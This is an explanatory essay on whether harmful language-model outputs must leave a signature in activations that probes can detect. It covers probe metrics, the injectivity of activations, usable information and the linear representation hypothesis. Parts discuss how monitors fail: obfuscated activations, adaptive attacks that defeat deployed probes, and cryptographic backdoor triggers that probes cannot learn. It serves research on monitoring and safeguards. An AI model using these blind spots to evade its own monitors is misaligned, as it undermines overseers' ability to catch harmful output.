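# Whether harmful generations must leave a detectable internal signature in language models

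## Activations, probes and four versions of the claim

Companies that run large language models want to catch dangerous output, such as instructions for a weapon or working attack code. They can use a text classifier, a separate model that judges the words going in and coming out. They can also use a probe, a much smaller classifier that takes as input the language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing text. The question is whether harmful output requires activations that some probe could recognise. People who disagree about the answer often have different claims in mind, because "some probe could recognise" can mean at least four things.

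### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the design step by step. The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table called the embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers, with *d* in the thousands for a large model. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

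Each layer makes two additions. Its attention block gathers information from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, and its feed-forward block then works on each position separately. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell.$$

After the last layer, $L$, a normalisation step rescales the vector. Many models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that doubling every entry changes nothing downstream. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then converts the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write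 the whole final step in one line, with LN for the normalisation:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)).$$

The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds. Only the draw is random, so apart from rounding differences, the model always computes the same activations for the same text.

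Counting one residual-stream vector per layer and token, a model with 32 layers and *d* = 4,096 computes about 65 million activation values for those 500 tokens, none of which are visible to a reader of the reply.

### Probes and how to score them

To build a probe, engineers run labelled texts through the language model, record its activations and train a classifier to predict the labels from them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained the probe on activations from one layer near the middle of the model, then compared its score on each new text with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system can intervene.

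The simplest kind is the linear probe, which scores an activation *h* by *w·h + b*. It multiplies each entry of *h* by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Suppose activations have three entries and training produces *w* = (1.5, 1, −2) and *b* = −0.5. The activation (2, −1, 0.5) then scores 3 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is above a threshold of 0, so the probe flags it. Lowering the first entry from 2 to 1 drops the score to −1, and the probe no longer flags it. Changing the original activation to (4, −4, 0.5) is a much larger change, but the score stays at 0.5. The score depends only on the activation's position along the direction of *w*, so movement at right angles to *w* doesn't affect it.

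Nonlinear probes, such as the small neural networks called MLP probes, can draw curved boundaries. A probe also has to combine information from many tokens into one verdict. Averaging the token scores can miss a few dangerous lines in a long document, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, kept a running average and took its highest value. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most. All of these probes take little computation because they reuse activations the language model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge the same text.

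At any threshold, a probe can miss a harmful case (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Recall is the share of harmful cases flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both. Because dangerous requests are rare, a probe needs a very low false positive rate to be useful. In a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, a probe with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Researchers therefore often report recall at a fixed false positive rate, commonly 1%. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar apply the same principle in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026). They set each monitor to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refuses, then compare how many harmful prompts it catches.

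The other common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at low false positive rates. Suppose a detector scores 5% of harmless texts above every harmful text and the other 95% below every harmful text. Its AUROC is 0.95, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate is zero, because any threshold strict enough to flag at most 1% of harmless texts misses all the harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues distrusted ordinary AUROC for this sort of reason and used a variant that gives more weight to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

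### The hope and the doubt

Activations come causally before outputs, and under the formula for the next token, the prompt can affect the reply only through them. The hope behind activation monitoring is that a dangerous output should therefore be detectable in the activations that produce it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that when Claude processes a dubious request, patterns in its activations reflect something like "this seems harmful" before any response exists. Anthropic adds that attackers will find these internal representations much harder to manipulate than the final output.

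A probe can also flag a problem while the model is still generating, whereas a judge that works from text has to wait for the text. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) makes this point about models that exploit flaws in their reward signal. A probe on the prompt can finish before the first token of the reply. Much of the practical work, including that of Kramár and colleagues and of Cunningham and colleagues, concerns prompts. A harmful generation is a slightly different target, because the relevant activations include those the model computes while it writes.

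The doubt is that the activations that cause a harmful output need not share any fixed pattern. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold more than 65,000 bits, so an enormous number of possible vectors must lead to the same token. Most of these vectors may never arise from real text, which would weaken this argument considerably. But if many different activations do lead to one harmful output, the output doesn't require any particular one of them, and a probe that has learned to recognise some may miss the others.

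Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) write in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* that signs of bad behaviour might be easier to detect inside a model than in its text, but that the original activations "may not be necessary, or sufficient" for predicting what the model does. They tested part of this by giving models two-choice questions with a user's hint or a planted instruction, and having monitors predict whether the hint or instruction had changed the answer. Some monitors used activations from the model's original run. Others used activations that the same model computed on an altered transcript, which the experimenters had paraphrased, packed into a single message or prefixed with a new system prompt. Across four models, monitors on the original runs reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, at most 0.014 above the best alternative.

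So most of the information those monitors used was available from a different computation over much the same text. This is evidence against the idea that the act itself leaves a unique internal trace. It is much weaker evidence against probes, because the alternative monitors also used activations, and the task was to detect swayed answers rather than harmful content.

### Four readings

For a given model and layer, let *x* be any text, prompt plus reply, that the model can generate, and let *A(x)* be the model's activations at that layer as it generates *x*. Let *y(x)* be 1 if the reply is harmful by an outside standard, such as a written policy, and 0 if not. A probe *g*, with its threshold built in, returns 1 to flag the text and 0 to pass it.

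- The unbounded reading: there is some function *g*, however complex, such that *g(A(x)) = y(x)* for every *x*.
- The simple-probe reading: there is a *g* in a stated simple class, such as the linear probes, such that *g(A(x)) = y(x)* for every *x*.
- The learned-probe reading: there is a training method which, given a feasible number of labelled examples, will very probably return a *g* that has high recall and a low false positive rate on fresh texts from ordinary traffic.
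- The adversarial reading: take the *g* that training returned and freeze it. For every input that an attacker can then find and that yields a harmful reply, *g* still returns 1, and its false positive rate on ordinary traffic is still low.

On each of these readings, a signature is a property of the activations that harmful generations have, harmless ones lack, and a probe allowed by that reading can detect. The unbounded and simple-probe readings claim that there is an allowed probe that is correct for every *x*, without exception. The learned-probe reading replaces "every *x*" with rates over a distribution, so a few misses do not refute it. The adversarial reading requires a particular trained probe to detect every harmful input.

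The simple-probe reading implies the unbounded one, but not the reverse. This is because a simple probe that separates all the cases is itself a function that separates them. People usually expect linear probes to be enough because of the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers only some.

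A simple probe may exist without anyone being able to find it from examples. One reason is that in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 200 activations, even random labels, provided the points are in general position (no accidental alignments among them). Mishra and colleagues used that many prompts per model, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, to rebuild an earlier monitor, Latent Guard. Infinitely many linear probes will fit such a training set perfectly but disagree on other inputs, and the examples alone are not enough to identify one that works on those inputs.

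*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) uses cryptography to construct a more extreme case, in which a model misbehaves on inputs picked out by a pseudorandom function. This function is quick to compute with a secret key, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. A function that separates the trigger inputs from the rest therefore exists, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can predict the triggers noticeably better than chance. Haralambiev extends the result to probes, arguing that activations are themselves quick to compute from the input. That step seems hasty, because a model that acts on the trigger must have the key somewhere in its weights and must work out the answer before it acts, so its activations may reveal what cannot be detected from the text. The theorem establishes that a separating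 function can exist without being learnable, but how far it limits probes on activations is less clear.

There is more practical evidence for the gap between ordinary traffic and inputs chosen by an attacker. A probe with 99% recall still misses one harmful case in a hundred, and an attacker can search for more like it. Researchers call activations obfuscated when a monitor scores them as harmless although the output is harmful. Kramár and colleagues built probes good enough for Google to deploy, but report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence. Their probes trained on short prompts also did badly on long ones, even without an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues report good results but give a similar warning, because the people who wrote their test attacks had been attacking other models and did not know about the probes.

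The inference is sound in the other direction, from the adversarial reading to the learned-probe reading, as long as the inputs an attacker could find include ordinary users' harmful requests. A frozen probe that flagged every harmful input an attacker could find would then flag those requests too.

### Necessary and sufficient signatures

Taken literally, "harmful generations must leave a signature" is a claim of necessity, meaning that every harmful generation has the signature. If some don't, the monitor has false negatives. Sufficiency is the converse, that every generation with the signature is harmful, and where it fails the monitor has false positives. A probe can trivially satisfy necessity by flagging everything, or sufficiency by flagging nothing. The two conditions are useful only together, so the unbounded and simple-probe readings require *g(A(x))* to equal *y(x)*, which entails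 both.

A real monitor can miss harmful requests and flag harmless ones for the same reason. Mishra and colleagues distinguish a score that tracks the model's judgment of a request from one that tracks its plan to refuse. If a probe has in effect learned the plan to refuse, it will miss a harmful request that the model is willing to answer, so the signal it detects is not necessary for harm. It will also flag a harmless request that the model is about to refuse out of excess caution, so the signal is not sufficient either. Similar subject matter can cause false alarms too. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as a test partly because harmful requests in that field look very much like ordinary questions about defending a network.

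False negatives matter more than false positives when a probe is the first of two stages. In Anthropic's system, a linear probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The system can tolerate a fair number of false positives from the probe because a flag leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal. False negatives get no second check. The same is true of Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage design, which treats traffic as harmless if the first stage does not flag it.

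## Information that is present and information a probe can read

The claim that harmful generations must leave a detectable signature is very nearly true if the probe can be any function of the activations, but the reason has little to do with harm. A transformer's activations almost always preserve the whole text, so a sufficiently complex function can recover the text and then classify it.

The residual stream at each position starts as the embedding of that position's token, so a probe with access to all the starting values could recover the text by looking them up in the embedding table. It is less obvious that the text can still be recovered after dozens of layers, or from a single vector of a few thousand numbers. Normalisation discards a vector's overall scale, attention averages over many positions, and additions to the residual stream can cancel each other out. Any of these steps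 could in principle give two different texts the same activations.

### Why different texts give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, in which each position takes information only from itself and earlier positions. Let *r(s; θ)* be the final-layer state at the last token of a text *s*, in a model with weights *θ*. Suppose the vocabulary and the maximum length of a text are finite. Suppose also that the developers draw the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, then train for *T* steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, every pair of texts satisfies

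$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T).$$

Mathematicians call a map with this property injective.

The proof uses real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions, as well as quotients with a non-zero denominator. A transformer is built entirely from such functions, as long as the nonlinear function in its feed-forward blocks is smooth, so *r(s; θ)* is an analytic function of the weights.

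Now take two different texts and define

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the weights make the two texts collide. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which the two texts don't collide. If they differ in their last token, switch off the layers, so that the final state is just an embedding plus a position vector, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, set one attention head so that the last position copies in the token at the first mismatch. Either way *h* is not zero everywhere, so the weights that make this pair collide have no volume. There are finitely many pairs, and finitely many sets without volume still have no volume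 between them. A random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of landing there.

Training also keeps the weights out of the bad set with probability one. Each step of gradient descent replaces *θ* with *θ − η∇L(θ)*, where *L* is the training loss and *η* the step size. This update is analytic too, and its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches or shrinks volume, is zero only on a set without volume. Everywhere else the update is locally reversible, so it can't map a region that has volume into a set that has none. The weights therefore keep a continuous distribution after every step, and such a distribution gives the bad set probability zero.

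von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked the result out layer by layer and listed what it leaves out, which includes gradient clipping and low-precision training. Both are common in practice. There is also a more basic gap. A computer stores each weight in a finite number of bits, so the weights it can represent form a finite set, and a finite set has no volume. Strictly, then, a theorem that allows exceptions on a set without volume guarantees nothing about any model that anyone has actually run. It makes collisions implausible, and the rest of the case has to come from measurement.

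Nikolaou and colleagues found strong evidence that different prompts produce different internal states in language models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs, in each of six models. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

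### Recovering the text

Injectivity means that the text is recoverable in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers it in practice. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT starts at the first position, runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one that reproduces the observed state. It then repeats this for each later position, using the tokens it has already recovered. The work grows only linearly with the length of the text, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly after trying about 0.2%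 of the vocabulary per token.

SIPIT needs the states at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used another method, which optimises a continuous vector at each position and converts it to a token only at the end. On ten-token prompts from GPT-2, it recovered 66.9% of texts exactly, and 97.5% with more optimisation steps and more candidate tokens. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings are close together. SIPIT recovered 100% in their comparison, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information.

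From here, the unbounded reading takes one more step. Recover the text *x* from the activations *A(x)*, then run the best available text classifier on it. The composite takes activations as input and returns a verdict, so it counts as a probe if probes can be arbitrarily complex. If harm depends only on the text, the ideal version of this probe is

$$g(A(x)) = y\big(A^{-1}(A(x))\big) = y(x),$$

which is correct for every *x*. (The model never processes the last token it draws, but that is normally just a marker for the end of the reply.)

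This argument is not specific to harm and would work equally well for texts that contain a prime number of letters. It also applies to an untrained network, because the theorem holds at random initialisation, before the network has learned anything. The composite has no obvious advantage over a text classifier, since it contains one, and there may be no practical way to compute it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts or outputs for harmful content can be computationally intractable, and recovering the text from activations first would not make the filtering easier.

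### Where the argument fails

Rounding limits how many different texts a model's internal state can distinguish. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) assume that a transformer's activations stay within a radius *r* and that vectors closer than a precision *ε* are indistinguishable. They show that such a transformer can distinguish at most $(1+2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ inputs made of *m* vectors with *d* entries each. Setting *m* = 1 gives the limit for a single last-token state, however long the text. For example, a state made of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are more possible 4,000-token texts than that, so some of them must share a last-token state.

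This is less damaging than it looks, because nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and a collision refutes the unbounded reading only if one text is harmful and the other harmless. A probe that reads the states at every position also avoids the problem, because the number of states grows with the length of the text. Coarser rounding could matter more. Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models after rounding activations to 8 bits, but found a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead and found none. That makes sense, because rounding the weights changes the network's calculations without reducing the number of values an activation can take.

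Someone who controls the weights can also create collisions on purpose. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of two tokens with the same embedding vector. If "water" and "bleach" shared a vector, two drink recipes that differed only in that word would produce identical activations, and no probe could distinguish them.

Finally, the argument assumes that the text determines the label. If the same text is harmful in one setting and harmless in another because of facts it doesn't contain, no function of the activations can label both cases correctly.

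### Information that a limited probe can use

With those exceptions, then, the unbounded reading is true and tells a monitoring team almost nothing. The trouble is with the measure of information behind it. Shannon's mutual information between activations *X* and a label *Y* is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty after. It places no limit on how much computation the prediction takes. An encrypted message has full mutual information with its contents, which is little help to anyone without the key.

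Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit into the definition. Choose a class *V* of allowed predictors. Each predictor *f* takes an activation *x* and returns a probability for every label, and *f[x](y)* is the probability it gives to the correct label *y*. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the class can reach or approach:

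$$H_V(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in V}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction that the class can make without the activations:

$$I_V(X\to Y) = H_V(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_V(Y\mid X).$$

If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon mutual information. For smaller classes it can be much lower. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have high total information about a label but low usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear way.

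Processing the activations can increase the information a probe can use, but it can't increase their Shannon information about *Y*. For any function *t* applied to the activations *X*, *I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)*, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. It holds because any prediction made from *t(X)* can also be made from *X* by computing *t* first. But this reasoning requires a predictor that can compute *t*. If *V* contains only linear probes and *t* is decryption, "decrypt, then apply a linear probe" is not in *V*, and the inequality fails for the information *V* can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA encryption. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same Shannon information about any label, given unlimited computation, but a language classifier can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the text.

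A transformer's layers are a form of processing in this sense. They can't add information about harm to what was in the text, but they can make it easier to extract. A linear probe on a middle layer may therefore succeed where one on the token embeddings fails, which is the real argument for probing. Because a deterministic model's activations contain no information that its complete input lacks, *Before the Choice* (2026) treats comparison with what can be reconstructed from the input as part of what a probing result means. Later layers can also keep the information but encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

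Restricting the class also generally reduces the number of labelled examples needed to guarantee an accurate estimate of usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from *N* examples is close to the true value with high probability, and for typical simple classes the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. This brings usable information close to the learned-probe reading, which also concerns finite training data. Both assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution.

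### Four points in a plane

A small example shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose a model is giving advice about pairs of drugs, and its activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 if the two drugs are dangerous together and −1 if the patient needs both. The second is 1 if the reply recommends combining them and −1 if it advises against it. The reply is harmful at (1, 1), where it recommends a dangerous combination, and at (−1, −1), where it advises against a necessary one. It is harmless at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All four cases are equally likely.

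The label has one bit of uncertainty, and the activation settles it completely, so the Shannon information is 1 bit. A linear probe can use none of it. Take the standard kind of linear probe that outputs probabilities, which passes the score *s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *b* through the logistic function. Its surprise is $\log_2(1+e^{-s})$ on a harmful case and $\log_2(1+e^{s})$ on a harmless one. The two harmful points have scores *b* + (*w*₁ + *w*₂) and *b* − (*w*₁ + *w*₂), which average to *b*. The two harmless points have scores *b* + (*w*₁ − *w*₂) and *b* − (*w*₁ − *w*₂), which also average to *b*. Both surprise functions are convex, so spreading the scores around *b* can only raise the average. The overall average surprise is therefore at least

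$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+e^{-b}) + \tfrac12\log_2(1+e^{b}) \;\ge\; 1,$$

with equality at *b* = 0. The best linear probe ignores the activations and gives every case a probability of one half, and the usable information is 0 bits.

Suppose the probe uses the product *h*₁*h*₂, which is 1 for both harmful points and −1 for both harmless ones. A logistic probe's average surprise then approaches zero as its weight increases, so the usable information is 1 bit. The multiplication adds no Shannon information, but it makes all of that information usable.

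Even with zero bits, a linear probe can be useful at some thresholds. A probe that flags a case when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1 catches (1, 1), always misses (−1, −1), and flags neither harmless point, so it has 50% recall with no false alarms. No other direction or threshold can catch both harmful points without a false alarm, because no straight line separates both harmful points from both harmless ones.

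In general, a linear probe can separate two finite sets of points exactly when their convex hulls have no point in common. The convex hull of a set is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If a linear score is above the threshold at every harmful point and below it at every harmless point, it is also above the threshold at every weighted average of the harmful points and below it at every weighted average of the harmless points, so the hulls cannot share a point. The converse is the hyperplane separation theorem. In the drug example, the hulls are the two diagonals of a square, which cross at (0, 0).

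The simple-probe reading has an exact meaning for linear probes. A model can generate only finitely many texts up to the maximum length. If the probe takes one vector per text, a perfect linear probe exists if and only if no weighted average of harmful activations equals a weighted average of harmless ones. This condition is demanding, because it fails if even one harmful activation equals a weighted average of harmless ones.

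Finding disjoint hulls in a sample is weak evidence, because a linear probe can fit even random labels if there are few enough examples. In *d* dimensions, it almost always can when there are somewhat fewer than 2*d* points in general position, and almost never can when there are many more. For *d* = 4,096, this threshold is around 8,000 examples, which is more than many probing datasets contain.

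If linear probes aren't enough, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) offers one principled way to choose a richer family. Two models can produce identical outputs while their final-layer activations differ by an affine change of coordinates (a reversible linear map plus a shift), so a family of probes should arguably not depend on which coordinates a model uses. Lee and Kondor prove that a family with this property must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree, provided its possible scores form a finite-dimensional linear space, which is a simple way to limit the probe's capacity. Linear probes are degree 1, and the product *h*₁*h*₂ is degree 2.

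A full degree-2 probe on 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe, so the experiments mostly used a compressed version built from products of linear scores. On a task that required checking agreement between tokens, the smallest compressed probe beat linear probes by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUROC across Pythia models of several sizes. So the pattern in the drug example occurs in the activations of real models, at least on a task chosen to bring it out.

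### Probes that do the work themselves

A more complex probe can extract more information from activations, but it can also learn to compute the answer itself. If a large neural network trained on activations detects harmful content very well, the language model may have already computed that the content was harmful, or the activations may have only preserved the words, which the probe learned to classify.

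Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that for Shannon information there is no difference. They studied BERT, an earlier language model that computes one vector per token from a whole sentence *S*, and asked how much its vectors reveal about grammatical labels *T*. If different sentences always give different vectors, BERT has an inverse, and applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

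$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

If a model gives every sentence different vectors, the sentence can be recovered from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues assumed this uniqueness and called the assumption mild. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved a version of it for decoder-only models.

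Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to measure information should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because a weaker one underestimates the information present. They also recognized that this makes the measurement seem rather pointless, since the answer is known in advance. In their tests with powerful probes, BERT's vectors predicted parts of speech better than fastText, which gives each word the same vector regardless of context, in only five of eleven languages. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for true Shannon information and reflects the limits of training on finite data. They suggested that researchers instead study how easily information can be extracted, and usable information is one way to make that precise.

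For a company running a monitor, it may not matter whether the language model or the probe computes the distinction between harmful and harmless text. A probe that catches attacks with little compute is useful either way. The difference matters more on inputs unlike the probe's training data. A probe that reads a distinction the language model already computes can draw on everything that model learned in training, while a probe that learned the distinction itself has only its few thousand examples. The difference also matters a great deal for the claim that harmful output leaves a signature, because if a probe could have succeeded on any faithful encoding of the text, its success is not evidence that the model represents harm.

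Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for over-powerful probes. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe to predict these labels. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. For part-of-speech tagging with vectors from ELMo, another early language model, they found:

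| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of keeping probes simple, didn't reliably help.

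Pimentel and colleagues objected that the best solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, and that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to penalise a probe for it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traced the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes entirely from the probe. That assumption is doubtful, because activations also encode word identity, some more accessibly than others. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation encodes the property. That seems too strong, because high selectivity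 shows only that the real labels are easier for this probe than arbitrary ones, which could also be true of plain word vectors.

A control is still useful if it matches the shortcut a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for a harm probe could shuffle labels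 within each topic. If the probe scored no better than this control, it would be detecting topics such as chemistry or hacking rather than harm.

Another response is to intervene on the model as well as read from it. If changing the part of the activation that supposedly encodes a variable changes the output as predicted, the model seems to be using that variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that intervening doesn't solve the problem of over-powerful probes.

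The method starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows. In one test, each sentence mentions two people and then has one give something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first checks whether the names come in the same order the second time, then uses the result to choose between them. Researchers train a reversible map that rewrites the network's activations in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold this intermediate result. They replace those coordinates with the ones from another sentence, map everything back and let the network finish. The intervention succeeds if the network's answer matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

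Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect one exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that solves it. Their assumptions are fairly weak, but a crucial one is that every layer is injective, which also makes the unbounded reading nearly trivial. They describe the map as an extreme form of overfitting because it needs perfect information about the network and its states. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples.

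In their experiments, though, the learned maps did work on held-out sentences. Nonlinear maps reached 100% success on the recipient task with randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task at all. They also worked very well on a 410-million-parameter model throughout its training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Someone with a flexible enough map could therefore "find" a step that checks for harm in an untrained network. Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect success only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

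## The linear representation hypothesis and what follows from it for harmful content

In the drug example, the activations determined the label, but a linear probe still couldn't recover it. Anyone who relies on a linear probe therefore needs a reason to think that real harmful generations fall on one side of a flat boundary. People usually cite the linear representation hypothesis, but that name covers several different claims, most of which have no direct bearing on harm.

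### Features as directions

The version that made the term popular comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if every feature *i* has a direction $W_i$ and the activation is a weighted sum of those directions,

$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots,$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature *i*. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

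Their main argument for expecting linear representations is that each layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded feature in one step. They accept that a network could build a nonlinear code and read it over several layers, but expect this to be inefficient. This argument makes linear codes likely but doesn't show that they are necessary.

A vector of *d* numbers has room for only *d* exactly perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Elhage and colleagues call representing more features than dimensions superposition. It causes interference, because each active feature slightly changes the readings for the others, but a network can tolerate this if few features are active at once.

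With superposition, a feature can also be encoded linearly but impossible to decode linearly. Suppose a single number encodes two on-off features as *h* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The possible values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so *h* determines both features exactly. But *x*₁ is on at 1 and 3 and off at 0 and 2, and no single threshold separates those pairs, so a linear probe can't read *x*₁ even though *h* is a linear sum of features, as the hypothesis requires. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, uses the term non-linear superposition for features that some decoder can recover accurately but no linear decoder can.

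In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng treat linear representation and linear accessibility as separate hypotheses. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear decoder. They prove that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*), which, ignoring constants, is about 20 times as many when 100 features are active. They also prove that about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough, so a model can still store a very large number of linearly readable features. A probe for harm depends on linear accessibility, which evidence for linear representation doesn't establish.

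### Strong, weak and causal forms

In the strong form of the hypothesis, all features are represented linearly; in the weak form, only some are. Lee and colleagues, who credit this distinction to Smith (2024), point out that the weak form is very hard to refute. If a feature turns out to be represented nonlinearly, a defender can always reply that the hypothesis didn't cover it. For the same reason, the weak form is of little use here. Researchers have found linear directions for film-review sentiment and for the latitude of cities, but harm could still be an exception.

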